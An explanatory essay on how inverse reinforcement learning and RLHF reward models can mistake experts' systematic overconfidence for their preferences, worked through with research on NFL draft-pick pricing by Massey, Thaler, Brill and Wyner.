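# Learning values from expert choices when the experts are reliably overconfident

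## What expert choices reveal, and what overconfidence does to them

Economists and machine learning researchers often try to infer what people value from what skilled people choose. But experts make mistakes, and some of those mistakes are biased in the same direction year after year. A program that learns from the experts' choices will treat such a mistake as a preference unless it can tell the two apart. One of the best-documented cases comes from American football. Every spring, National Football League (NFL) teams take turns choosing new players in the draft, and they can trade their turns.

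In *The Loser's Curse*, an economic study of the NFL draft, Massey and Thaler (2013) give the example of a team that trades the 12th and 31st picks for the 4th. Teams exchanged two picks for one in 212 (68%) of the trades they analysed that involved only that year's picks.

Whether such a trade makes sense to the team depends on how likely it thinks the early pick is to become a star and how much it values a star, and nobody outside the team can see either. Suppose the two later picks would bring two decent players worth 1 unit each, and the early pick would bring either a star or a complete flop worth nothing. A team that puts the chance of a star at 40% and values a star at 6 units expects 2.4 units from the early pick. So does a team that puts the chance at 20% and values a star at 12 units. Both teams make the trade because 2.4 is more than 2, so an outsider who sees only the trade can't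 tell them apart.

### The rules of the draft

The NFL draft has seven rounds, and each of the 32 clubs gets one pick per round. The club with the worst record in the previous season picks first and the champion picks last. Clubs can trade picks for other picks or for players, before or during the draft. A drafted player can sign only with the club that chose him, typically for four or five years.

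The league also limits what a team can spend on players in a year. This salary cap rose from $34.6 million in 1994 to $128 million in 2009. The cap matters a good deal when inferring values from choices. Massey and Thaler point out that a rich owner in baseball or European soccer can buy stars simply because he likes having them, so nobody can call the price too high without knowing his tastes. In the NFL, a team that spends money on one star can't offer that money to other players.

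A new player's pay depends largely on how early his team picked him. Before 2011 the league gave each team a separate allowance for its rookies (first-year players), with bigger allowances for teams that held high first-round picks, and these allowances largely determined what each pick earned. Teams and agents still haggled a lot. A former Green Bay Packers negotiator recalled in Sports Illustrated (2014) that agents had no fixed rates to go by and preferred to wait for someone else to set the market.

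The NFL's 2011 labour agreement introduced a wage scale. Its formula, set out in the agreement's text in Over the Cap's *NFL Collective Bargaining Agreement*, turns a player's round and position in the draft into a minimum share of the rookie pay pool. Pay at the very top fell steeply. The first pick of 2010, Sam Bradford, signed for six years and $78 million, while the first pick of 2011, Cam Newton, signed for four years and $22 million, according to the league's news article *Trade winds blow thanks to rookie 'slotting' system*. The fall seems to come from a separate limit on yearly raises rather than from the wage scale. Keefer, in *The 2011 NFL Collective Bargaining Agreement and Drafted Player Compensation*, found that the scale raised pay in the first two rounds, but that the limit more than cancelled this increase for first-round players. The first pick cost much more in 2010 than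 in 2011, and anyone who pools choices from before and after the agreement has to allow for that.

### Working back from choices to values

A reward is a numerical statement of what a chooser values. For chess it's easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Nobody has such a formula for most things people care about, including building a football team. Researchers do have demonstrations, which are recorded expert choices, or sequences of choices, used as training data. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines a demonstration as a record of the situations an expert faced and the action the expert took in each. The record does not include the reward. For a football draft, it would list the players still available, the team's place in the order, its room under the salary cap, and the pick or trade the team made.

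Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward from behaviour, given a model of how rewards produce behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies the reward and the program finds good behaviour by trial and error. Ng and Russell introduced IRL in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as the problem of extracting a reward from "observed, optimal behavior". Economists had already been working on the inverse problem for years, calling it dynamic discrete choice, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the standard versions of the two approaches are the same model. His examples include a health economist who tries to work out from physicians' treatment decisions how they weigh risk against benefit.

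Imitation learning is a simpler option that skips the reward and trains a program to do whatever the expert would do. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the difference as learning how an expert acts versus learning why. Learning why is harder but more useful in situations the expert never faced. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, a model of travellers' route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

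To infer reward from behaviour, the learner must assume something about how the two are linked. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link the planner. The planner is the rule, rational or not, that turns a chooser's reward into behaviour, and it includes all of the chooser's biases and false beliefs. Two teams with the same reward will draft differently if one overrates its scouts.

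According to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), IRL work usually assumes that people behave optimally, apart from some noise, given how the world really works. For the draft, that would mean that teams know how often each kind of prospect becomes a star.

### Noisy choice and reward models

The "some noise" part has a standard formula. If V(a) is the value that the chooser expects from option a, the probability of choosing a is proportional to exp(β × V(a)). Written out in full:

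P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / [the sum of exp(β × V(b)) over every available option b]

People who choose this way are called "Boltzmann-rational", after the physicist whose equation has the same form. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) describes the rule as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. They choose better options more often, and β (beta) controls how much more often. In the trade from earlier, moving up is worth 2.4 units to the team and staying put is worth 2. The team moves up 50% of the time at β = 0, 60% at β = 1, 88% at β = 5, and almost always at β = 20. As β grows without limit, the chance of choosing the best option approaches 100%. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) therefore treats β as a measure of how rational the person is.

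Kang derives this formula by assuming that hidden influences affect each choice. Each option's value gets a random bonus or penalty that the chooser can see and the analyst can't, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. In a draft room, the bonus might be a coach's liking for a certain player. If the bonuses are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the choice probabilities exactly match the formula. The derivation works only if these influences are pure chance, with no tendency to favour one sort of option over another.

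The same mathematics is behind a good deal of today's language model training. A reward model is a learned function that scores outputs, usually trained on people's choices between pairs of outputs. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula then links the pick to the two scores, r(i) and r(j):

P(i beats j) = exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j))))

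This is the noisy-choice formula with two options and β set to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 points to every answer's score doesn't change the probabilities. In the training that Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, engineers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and show it many pairs of chosen and rejected answers. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's pick. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the penalty is about 2.13. Training adjusts the model to make the total penalty small. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers then train a second language model to write answers that score well.

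A football team trading draft picks also makes this kind of choice, since it compares two bundles of picks and takes one. Mathematically, the trade is the same kind of data as a rater's choice of the better of two answers.

### Random error and bias

Random error isn't much of a problem for a learner with plenty of data. A scout who happens to rate one player too high is as likely to rate the next one too low, so the errors cancel out over many choices. The typical error in the average of 100 independent judgements is a tenth of that in a single judgement. Bias is error in a consistent direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. If every scout rates tall quarterbacks five points too high, the average rating from 10,000 scouts will also be five points too high.

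In the trade example, the team values a star at 6 units, gives the prospect a 40% chance of becoming one, and has a β of 5, so it moves up 88% of the time. Suppose that only 20% of prospects like this one become stars. At the true odds, the early pick is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 units, and the trade loses 0.8 units. Under the noisy-choice formula, the team would never choose a losing option more than half the time, whatever β is. A learner who assumes that the team knows the true odds therefore can't explain the 88% as noise and has to infer a different reward. With β at 5, the choices fit a star value of 12 units, because 0.2 × 12 − 2 = 0.4, the same advantage that the team thought it saw. The learner concludes that the team values stars twice as much as it does. With ten times as many trades, the learner would reach the same wrong value and be more confident in it.

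Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and that repeated mistakes distort an inference that allows only for noise. Reward models have the same weakness. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that a single fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise, so the reward model learns biased judgements, and systems trained on it can repeat or even amplify them. They mention physicians who stick with a first diagnosis, such as asthma, and discount later signs of heart failure. A reward model trained on those physicians' choices would give high scores to answers that make the same error.

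### What "overconfidence" means

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" to mean three different things, which Moore and Healy distinguish in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) with the example of a ten-question quiz. A student who thinks she got five answers right when she got three has overestimated herself. If she thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her, she has ranked herself too high, or "overplaced" herself. The third meaning is excessive certainty, or "overprecision". When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains an answer, such as the length of the Nile, the range contains it less than half the time. A calibrated person, one whose stated probabilities match how often things happen, would be right nine times in ten.

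Evidence for one kind of overconfidence isn't evidence for the others. After a hard quiz, people tend to overestimate their own score but believe they did worse than everybody else. After an easy one, they tend to underestimate their score but believe they did better. Excessive certainty is more persistent. Some ways of asking the question reduce it, but it didn't reverse in the studies that Moore and Healy review.

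Excessive certainty is the sense that matters most for the draft, and from here on "overconfidence" means treating one's own judgement as more accurate than it is, so that forecasts are too extreme. The link between too much certainty and extreme forecasts takes a little arithmetic. A sensible forecast lies somewhere between the average for similar cases and whatever the new evidence suggests:

forecast = average + w × (signal − average)

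The fraction w is the evidence weight. It should be close to 1 when the evidence is very reliable and close to 0 when it's mostly noise. If true quality and error are both normally distributed, the right weight is the variance of true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error.

Suppose the average prospect is worth 50 points, true quality typically varies by 20 points either way, and scouting grades are typically off by 20 points too. Then w should be 400 / (400 + 400) = 0.5, and a player with a grade of 90 should get a forecast of 70. A team that thinks its scouts are typically off by only 10 points will use 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8 and forecast 82, which is 12 points too high. For a player with a grade of 55, the same team's forecast is only 1.5 points too high, and for a player with a grade of 10, it is 18 when it should be 30. This kind of overconfidence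 overrates the players who look best, underrates the ones who look worst, and has little effect on those in the middle, so it differs from general optimism.

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that intuitive forecasts regress too little toward the average, and Massey and Thaler expect football executives to be especially prone to this error. Over their first five years, first-round picks have more seasons in which they start no games (15.3%) than seasons in which they make the Pro Bowl, the league's all-star game (12.8%). But an executive who pulls every forecast toward averages like these is admitting that he can't tell the good players from the great ones, which he was hired to do. More information may not help. In experiments with clinical psychologists and horse-race bettors, it made people more confident, and teams collect more and more of it as the draft approaches, especially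 about the top prospects.

Massey and Thaler also report that scouts predict exceptional careers more often than they happen, and that among players expected to be superstars, higher ratings didn't go with better performance. They give no figures for either finding, so it's hard to know how much weight to put on them. If scouts are overconfident in this way, the teams that listen to them should overpay most at the very top of the draft. Massey and Thaler did find picks overpriced there, but a team that simply likes stars would overpay there too.

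## Measuring whether the experts' choices miss their goal

To tell whether teams overvalue a draft pick, we need to know both what they give up for it and what they gain from it. Massey and Thaler measured both in *Overconfidence vs. Market Efficiency in the National Football League* (2005), which they expanded in 2013 as *The Loser's Curse*. They estimated each pick's relative market value from trades between teams. They then put a money value on the drafted players' performance, subtracted the players' pay, and checked whether the remainder fell from pick to pick as fast as the market value did. They had expected it to fall more slowly, but it rose through most of the first round.

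One of their examples comes from the 2004 draft, in which the New York Giants held the 4th pick and wanted a quarterback. They thought Eli Manning was the best in the draft, but to get him they would have to give the San Diego Chargers three picks in addition to the 4th: the 65th that year, and their first- and fifth-round picks the year after. Or they could move down to 7th, where they could expect to get Ben Roethlisberger, the consensus third-best quarterback, and receive the 37th pick from the Cleveland Browns. Choosing Manning over Roethlisberger therefore meant having four fewer picks, and the first pick had historically earned about 60% more than the seventh on his first contract. The Giants chose Manning and gave up about as much as teams had in earlier trades for the first pick, so the question is whether teams can tell players apart well enough to justify such trades.

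### What teams pay for a pick

Massey and Thaler collected 1,078 trades made between 1983 and 2008. They set aside 663 that included players as well as picks, and another 7 with recording errors. Of the rest, 314 involved only picks from the year of the trade.

Each of these trades gives one equation. If a team swaps the 4th pick for the 12th and 31st, and the two sides are worth the same, then v(4) = v(12) + v(31), where v is the price of a pick. A few hundred equations of this kind can't pin down a separate price for each of more than 200 picks. Massey and Thaler therefore assumed that prices follow a smooth curve with only two adjustable numbers, λ (lambda) and β (beta, which has nothing to do with the β in the noisy-choice formula):

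v(t) = exp(−λ × (t − 1)^β)

Here t is the pick's place in the draft. The first pick has a trade value of 1, and every other pick's trade value is a fraction of that. A larger λ makes trade value fall faster, and a β below 1 means that the sharpest percentage drops come at the very top. The best fit to the trades was λ = 0.146 and β = 0.698. For the 10th pick, 9^0.698 is about 4.64, and multiplying by 0.146 gives 0.68. Since exp(−0.68) is 0.51, teams traded the 10th pick as if it were worth about half the first.

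This is the trade price curve. The table gives its value at several picks, as a percentage of the first pick's value, along with separate estimates for the earliest and latest trades.

| Pick | 1983–2008 | 1983–1992 | 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 68% | 62% | 75% |
| 10 | 51% | 44% | 59% |
| 16 | 38% | 32% | 46% |
| 32 | 20% | 16% | 25% |
| 64 | 7% | 6% | 9% |

On the full-period curve, the 4th pick has a market value of 0.73 of the first pick, and the 12th and 31st together have 0.67, so a team that moved up in that trade would give up slightly less than it received. The curve's exact steepness depends on which trades are included. Massey and Thaler excluded one trade because it alone changed the estimates dramatically, making the curve steeper. When they added trades that involved future picks, the market value of the 32nd pick rose from 20% to 28% of the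 first. The curve was steep in every version, though it became flatter over the years, which they read as a sign that teams were slowly learning.

The curve fits the trades almost perfectly, mainly because teams were using a shared list of trade values for picks. Mike McCoy, an engineer who owned part of the Dallas Cowboys, drew up the list, now known as The Chart, in 1991. He based it on about 40 trades made between 1987 and 1990, according to *The Fortune Teller’s Trade Chart* (Massey and Drapkin, 2021), an article for the football analytics site PFF. McCoy wanted to describe what teams had been giving up for picks, not work out what they should give up. Cowboys staff took The Chart with them when they moved to other clubs, and teams began to use it openly in negotiations. Between 1983 and 2008, the typical gap between a trade and The Chart's values halved, and the number of trades tripled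 to more than 20 a year.

A team that reads a price off The Chart is repeating the judgement of a handful of teams in the late 1980s, so a few hundred trades shouldn't be counted as a few hundred separate expert judgements. The team may even think the price is wrong. McCoy told Massey and Thaler that "a standard price list also protects you", and a general manager who sells the first pick at a discount can expect trouble from fans and the press. Each team still decides for itself whether to trade at the going price, so its decision to move up or down may be better evidence of its views than the price is.

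Trades for future picks have the same problem. Teams follow a rule of thumb that a pick this year buys a pick one round higher next year, so a third-round pick now buys a second-round pick next year. Massey and Thaler found that 26 of the 35 trades that swapped one pick for one future pick followed the rule exactly. The prices imply that teams discount the future at 136% a year, which makes a pick next year worth only 42% of the same pick now. A program that assumed this rate reflected what teams value would conclude that they hardly care about next season. Perhaps some general managers hardly care because they expect to lose their jobs before then. But the rule also depends on the number of teams in a round, which has no obvious connection to how patient anyone is.

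### What the players bring

To complete the comparison, Massey and Thaler needed a measure of players' worth that didn't come from the draft, so they based one on veterans' pay. By their sixth season, nearly all players have had the chance to negotiate with any team, so their pay depends much more on how they have played than on how early a team drafted them.

They sorted each player's seasons into five categories: selected for the Pro Bowl, started at least 14 of the 16 games, started 1 to 13, started none, or out of the league. Using 3,014 seasons by players in their sixth to eighth years, they estimated how pay depends on a player's position and his record over the previous five years, with recent years counting more. In 2008 dollars, estimated pay was about $0.9 million for a season with no starts, $1.9 million for an occasional starter, $4.8 million for a regular starter, and $8.2 million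 for a Pro Bowl season.

They used this price list to value 17,155 seasons from drafted players' first five years, then subtracted what each player counted against the salary cap. The difference is the player's surplus value. They kept players who had dropped out of the league in the data, because removing them would have made every pick look better than it was. Surplus matters because the cap limits what a team can spend. A team that gets $4 million worth of play for $3 million has $1 million left to spend on somebody else.

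The next table compares the first two rounds. The dollar figures are averages per player per season, and the trade prices are the formula's averages over picks 1–32 and 33–64.

| | First round | Second round | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade price (first pick = 1) | 0.43 | 0.12 | 28% |
| Performance value | $4.10 million | $2.53 million | 62% |
| Pay | $3.08 million | $1.36 million | 44% |
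| Surplus value | $1.02 million | $1.17 million | 115% |

If teams cared only about average surplus and judged it correctly, the first and last rows would have the same percentage. Instead, second-round picks sell for little more than a quarter of the price of first-round picks but bring slightly more surplus. Prices fall much faster than performance even before subtracting pay.

Within the first round, surplus rises by about $25,000 a season with each later pick (standard error about $3,000), from roughly $0.6 million at the first pick to $1.4 million at the 32nd. It declines after that. The first pick brings the best player on average, but his extra salary exceeds the value of his extra performance. One sentence in the discussion of the September 2012 manuscript describes surplus as declining throughout the first round. This must be a slip, because it contradicts the regression, the graph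 and the next sentence.

The size of the rise in surplus is less certain than the rise itself. The straight-line estimate more than doubles between the first pick and the 32nd, but a smoothed curve that Massey and Thaler drew through the same data peaks only about 20% above its value at the first pick. They warn that the exact values change with the model, though the general shape holds under many changes to it.

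### Problems with the yardstick

The dollar value of performance isn't fully independent of the teams' judgement, because the same teams set veterans' pay. In 2004, the economist Stephen Bronars assumed that draft prices, rather than veterans' pay, were right, and concluded that the league underpays its stars. Massey and Thaler reply that they can use a third measure, performance on the field, to decide which market is wrong. But they still need veterans' pay to say how many ordinary seasons a Pro Bowl season is worth.

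Some critics suspected that the salary cap holds veterans' pay below what an open market would give, and that this hides some of the value of the best players. When Massey and Thaler raised all performance values by 20%, surplus still rose through the first round. When they raised them by 50%, surplus fell by about 20% from the start of the round to the end, compared with a fall of about 75% in trade prices over the same picks. The most striking result, that the first pick is worth less than the last pick of the round, therefore depends on how performance is valued. If true values were 50% higher than measured, that error would also explain a good part of the gap between prices and surplus, though prices would still fall much faster.

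They also compared picks by performance on the field, leaving money out. For each first-round pick in the drafts from 1991 to 2004, they found every pair of later picks that The Chart valued at 90 to 100% of that pick, which gave 8,526 possible trades down. On average, the pairs produced 5.4 more starts per season than the single picks, with no overall loss of Pro Bowl selections. The pairs had more starts in 74% of cases.

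Counting starts favours two players over one, and a team can have only 22 regular starters. If the team keeps only the better of the two players, the gain shrinks to 0.83 starts per season, at about half the salary cost. This assumes that the team can tell which player is better once both have arrived.

A "start" is also a crude measure, because a brilliant starter and a barely adequate one count the same. For wide receivers, whose main job is catching passes, Massey and Thaler used the yards each player gained instead. Surplus again rose sharply through the first round and peaked somewhere in the second.

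### How well teams tell players apart

The study's most quoted result does not depend on salary data. Massey and Thaler calculated how often a player turns out better than the next player chosen at his position, by a measure such as games started in his first five seasons. Across all rounds, positions and years, this happened 52% of the time. Teams with no ability to judge talent would get 50%.

Neighbouring players, who were typically seven picks apart, should be close in expected performance. If careers are normally distributed around what one should expect of them, a 52% success rate means that the earlier player's expected performance is about 0.07 standard deviations higher. Ten such steps would add up to 0.7 standard deviations, and the earlier player would then do better about 69% of the time. A team could state these odds correctly and still be right only 52% of the time about neighbours.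 The 52% rate is evidence of overconfidence only when compared with the price of moving up, and the trade price falls by 43% from the 1st pick to the 8th. Even that comparison is loose, because the 52% includes late rounds, where prices hardly differ and many players never start a game.

The figure also doesn't measure how much better the better player is. If the choice between two players is a toss-up 96% of the time, and the other 4% of the time the earlier one becomes a superstar worth ten ordinary players, he will come out ahead in only 52% of comparisons but be worth 36% more on average. A low success rate can therefore go with a large average difference in value if a few of the successes are enormous.

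The players whom teams traded up to get are a better test of private knowledge. A team that gives up extra picks for a particular player presumably believes it has seen something in him, and it gives up so much that it needs to be right just to break even. Massey and Thaler compared 221 such players with 3,409 others on four measures: staying in the league, games played, games started and Pro Bowl selections. The traded-for players did not do detectably better than their draft position predicted on any of the four. With 221 players, a small advantage could go undetected. The estimates were slightly positive, with traded-for players 2.7% more likely to be in the league.

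### Do better traders win more games?

Teams presumably want to win, and surplus is only a stand-in for that. Massey and Thaler therefore used the surplus curve to score every team's trades, so a team gained credit for swapping an early pick for several later ones. They added up each team's scores from its last four drafts and checked whether teams with higher totals won more, after allowing for their records in the previous four years. The data covered 393 team-seasons from 1997 to 2008.

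Teams that traded better won slightly more games. Each extra point of trade value, equal to the surplus from one first pick, was associated with a winning percentage 0.57 percentage points higher (standard error 0.28). A team three points (one standard deviation) above average would win about a quarter of a game more per 16-game season. The result is barely statistically significant by the usual test, and falls just short after adjusting for how many picks each team had.

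Massey and Thaler report a much larger effect in the last four years of the data, when trading one standard deviation better was associated with 1.5 more wins a season. This result is hard to interpret. If the effect was that large in four of the twelve years and averaged a quarter of a win overall, it was probably around zero or negative in the other eight. Three points of trade value are also worth only perhaps $2 million or $2.5 million of extra performance a season, under 2% of the 2009 salary cap, which seems far too little to produce 1.5 wins.

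Massey and Thaler themselves raise a likelier explanation, that teams that trade well are also well run in other ways. New England and Philadelphia, two of the best traders by this measure, also gambled on fourth down more often than most teams, which an earlier economic study had found to be good strategy. The regression provides no evidence that buying early picks wins games, and only weak evidence that selling them does.

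### Prices with perfect foresight

All these comparisons need some kind of model, which general managers may not trust. Massey and Drapkin tried to make the case without one. They asked how much each pick would be worth to a fortune teller who knew exactly how every player would turn out. For each draft from 2011 to 2016, they ranked players by their salary-cap cost in their fifth year, when they had typically reached a market-priced contract. In the 2012 draft, Andrew Luck ranked first at $24.59 million, followed by Russell Wilson at $21.9 million and Kirk Cousins at $19.95 million. Teams had chosen Luck 1st, Wilson 75th and Cousins 102nd, but the fortune teller would have taken them with the first three picks, in that order.

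On The Chart, the 32nd pick is worth about 20% of the first. For the fortune teller, the 32nd-best player was worth between 34% and 48% of the best, depending on the year. Real teams can't see the future, so the first pick is sometimes a flop and the 32nd sometimes a star. Massey and Drapkin argue that this uncertainty can only make the true curve flatter than the fortune teller's. If so, The Chart is too steep in every year they measured, even before counting the first pick's pay, which is about 3.5 times that of the last pick of the round.

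The argument is nearly right, but "impossible" is too strong. Suppose a draft has 224 players. The best is worth 25 units, the 32nd-best is worth 10, and everyone except the best averages 3. Scouts can always spot the best player but can't tell the others apart. The first pick is worth 25 units and every other pick 3, so the 32nd pick is worth 12% of the first. With perfect foresight it would be worth 40%. Uncertainty makes the drop from the first pick to the 32nd much steeper here because scouts can't distinguish the other good players from the poor ones, which lowers the value of the 32nd pick but not the first.

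Uncertainty can't make the first pick worth more than the best player, or the first ten picks together worth more than the ten best players. The curve could still be steep if scouts were excellent at identifying the very best players and much worse further down. The 2012 draft looks a little like this, since teams judged Luck correctly but picked Wilson and Cousins too late. But the averages from earlier drafts don't fit this pattern. If scouts were that good at the top, performance would drop sharply after the first few picks, and second-round players wouldn't have delivered 62% of the value of first-round players. Massey and Drapkin's conclusion probably holds, but it depends on evidence about how well scouts do and can't be proved by logic alone.

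Like the original study, their curve uses salaries to measure what players are worth. If the best players are worth more to their teams than they can earn under the salary cap, the fortune teller's curve should be steeper too.

### After the 2011 pay cut

The surplus results used draft-pick salaries from contracts signed before the 2011 labour agreement, which cut pay at the top of the draft. Lower salaries increase the surplus from early picks, so the pattern might have disappeared. Massey and Thaler wrote in 2012 that it had not, because the cuts mainly affected the top three to five picks. Only one season had been played under the new rules, so they could know the new salaries but not how the new players' careers would go.

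The cut was also less drastic than it looks if you compare only the contracts just before and after it. The first pick of 2011 signed for an average of $5.5 million a year, down from $13 million for the first pick of 2010. But Massey and Thaler report that only a tenth of first-round seasons in their 1994–2008 data cost more than about $5.4 million in 2008 dollars. Contract averages and salary cap charges aren't quite the same, but the new pay for a first pick seems to fall near the top of the range in which they first found the pattern, and the agreement mostly undid a later surge.

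More recent data support them. *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function* (Brill and Wyner, 2024) used data from 2013 to 2023, well after the change. Trade prices still fell steeply from early picks to later ones, and the top picks still brought less surplus on average than picks later in the first round.

Brill and Wyner found that quarterbacks have both a higher average value and a wider spread of outcomes than players at other positions. In Massey and Thaler's data, veteran quarterbacks earned over 50% more than veterans at the next best-paid position. A single curve for all positions may therefore undervalue the first pick for a team that needs a quarterback and overvalue it for a team that already has one. But quarterbacks can't fully explain the original result, because surplus followed almost the same path among wide receivers alone and among offensive linemen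 alone.

The Brighter Side of News' *NFL teams may be overpaying to move up in the draft* describes a newer study of ten years of drafts, in which players from the last third of the first round performed no better than players from the first third of the second. On Massey and Thaler's trade price curve, picks in the second group trade for about a third less. Each group has only about 110 players, so a modest difference could easily go unnoticed. A first-round contract also gives the team an option on a fifth year, which has value even if the player is no better. The finding fits the older results, but it concerns picks in the 20s, 30s and 40s and can't show whether the first few picks are worth what teams trade for them.

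Teams still use The Chart. Thomas Dimitroff, who ran the Atlanta Falcons' drafts from 2008 to 2020, told PFF that clubs generally have their own versions but "fall back to the traditional chart" when two versions conflict. An article from Dartmouth quotes Bill Belichick, the longtime New England coach, saying much the same.

Massey and Thaler argue that if draft picks are overpriced, competition won't necessarily correct the prices, because a smart team has no way to push them down. In a stock market, an investor who thinks a share is overpriced can borrow it, sell it and profit if it falls, but nobody can do that with a draft pick. Only the team that owns the first pick can sell it, and that is usually the worst team in the league. Massey and Thaler are responding to the Nobel laureate Gary Becker, who argued that it doesn't matter if most people can't calculate the odds, because the few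 who can will end up in the jobs that require it.

Teams are also slow to learn. A coach who gambles on fourth down finds out within seconds whether it worked. Even so, Massey and Drapkin point out that coaches took about 19 years to change their habits after the first prominent study of those decisions. A general manager who trades up has to wait years to find out whether it worked, and few teams keep track. But the prices may also have lasted because teams want something that average surplus doesn't measure. Brill and Wyner object that calling general managers irrational depends on an assumption about what they are trying to maximise.

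## Testing whether the gap is a mistake or a different goal

Massey and Thaler assume that teams want as much performance as they can fit under the salary cap. If teams know the odds, they must want something else that early picks supply better than later ones. To tell a mistake from a different goal, researchers have looked for other evidence that teams are overconfident, or that they want rare stars, have private information about particular players, have managers who fear for their jobs, or simply follow a price list.

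### Paying for the chance of a star

Brill and Wyner (2024) defend the teams in detail in *The Winner of the NFL Draft is Not Necessarily Cursed*, later revised as *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function*. They suspect that teams care less about how good a player will be on average than about the chance that he'll be exceptional. This is called right-tail value, after the right-hand end of a graph of possible outcomes. The idea is plausible because only one team wins the Super Bowl each year, and only one quarterback plays at a time, so two decent quarterbacks can't do the job of one great one.

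Their model splits a player's prospects into two parts. A player chosen at pick x has some probability, b(x), of being a bust. If he isn't a bust, his value as a share of the salary cap follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The chance of a bust and the shape of the curve both depend on the pick. The chance that the player's value exceeds some threshold r is then:

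P(value > r at pick x) = (1 − b(x)) × P(value > r at pick x, if he isn't a bust)

A team that wants only stars would value each pick by this probability. To use invented numbers, suppose an early pick has a 20% chance of being a bust and a later pick has a 30% chance, and busts are worth nothing. If the early pick isn't a bust, its value follows a Beta(1, 11.5) distribution, which averages 8% of the cap. If the later pick isn't a bust, its value follows Beta(1, 19), which averages 5%.

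| What the team values | Early pick | Later pick | Later as a share of early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 6.4% of the cap | 3.5% of the cap | 55% |
| Chance of exceeding 10% of the cap | 23.8% | 9.5% | 40% |
| Chance of exceeding 19.7% of the cap | 6.4% | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chance of exceeding 30% of the cap | 1.3% | 0.08% | 6% |

The players are the same in every row, but the later pick's relative value falls from 55% to 6% as the team becomes choosier. Brill and Wyner found that a threshold of 19.7% of the cap best reproduced the prices in actual trades. Eight of 65 established starting quarterbacks reached that level, and no player at any other position did.

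So a team that knew the odds perfectly could pay these prices if it cared about almost nothing except finding one of those quarterbacks. Taken literally, the rule also treats a player worth 19% of the cap as no better than a bust. No general manager thinks that way, but a milder preference for stars would shift prices in the same direction.

### One trade, three verdicts

In the 2013 NFL draft, the Miami Dolphins traded the 12th and 42nd picks to the Oakland Raiders for the 3rd. Which team got the better deal depends on how the picks are valued.

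| Yardstick | 3rd pick | 12th and 42nd picks | Better deal for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chart, in points | 2,200 | 1,200 + 480 = 1,680 | Dolphins |
| Average surplus per season | about $0.7 million | about $0.9 million + $1.2 million = $2.1 million | Raiders |
| Expected elite players (first pick = 1) | about 0.79 | about 0.46 + 0.14 = 0.60 | Dolphins |

The surplus figures come from Massey and Thaler's straight-line estimates, which use salaries from before the 2011 pay cut. Cheaper contracts for top picks would narrow the Raiders' advantage, but the Raiders would probably still be well ahead because they received two picks for one.

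The last row assumes that the chance of getting an elite player falls from pick to pick exactly as trade prices do. Under that assumption, the 3rd pick offers 79% of the first pick's chance, and the other two offer 60% between them.

That row matches The Chart because Brill and Wyner chose their threshold to fit trade prices, so the match isn't independent support for the Dolphins.

The Dolphins used the 3rd pick on Dion Jordan, a defensive end, and no defensive end reached the 19.7% threshold. No team took a quarterback that year until the 16th pick. The Dolphins may have had to outbid teams with other plans for the 3rd pick, but that doesn't explain why they thought a defensive end was worth it. They may also have prized stars at other positions, but counting those stars would mean a lower threshold, which makes the predicted prices fall less steeply.

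### Making superstars worth more

Massey and Thaler considered the objection that they undervalued superstars, but doubted it. A football team has 53 players, so one player can do less than in basketball. Teams also find great players throughout the draft, such as Peyton Manning at 1st and Tom Brady at 199th. And stars are already worth far more on Massey and Thaler's price list, where the top 1% of players are worth more than twice as much as players at the 94th percentile, who are worth twice as much as players at the 72nd.

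They tested the objection by raising the value of players who made all three of the main all-star teams, about seven players a season. When they raised it by 50%, surplus still rose by $22,000 with each later pick in the first round. When they doubled it, surplus rose by $16,000 per pick.

If the trend in those results continues, surplus would stop rising once these players were worth somewhere between three and four times the original value. An average Pro Bowl season was worth $8.2 million, so at that value a season from one of these players would be worth more than a fifth of the 2009 cap, which is close to Brill and Wyner's threshold. Even then, surplus would only be flat across the first round, while trade prices fall by 80%.

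Trading down in the hypothetical two-for-one trades gained an average of 5.4 starts a season. It brought more starts and at least as many Pro Bowls 61% of the time, and fewer Pro Bowls with no more starts 24% of the time. Pro Bowl selections fell detectably at only three of the 32 first-round positions and rose at nine. The results were much closer if the team could keep only the better of its two new players. Trading down then did better 48% of the time and worse 40% of the time.

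These results count against the explanation that teams want Pro Bowl players, but Brill and Wyner's explanation concerns much rarer players. A Pro Bowl season was worth about 6% of the 2009 cap, roughly a third of their threshold. The 8,526 trades also reuse about 448 first-round picks, roughly 19 times each, so they contain far fewer than 8,526 independent chances to find such a player.

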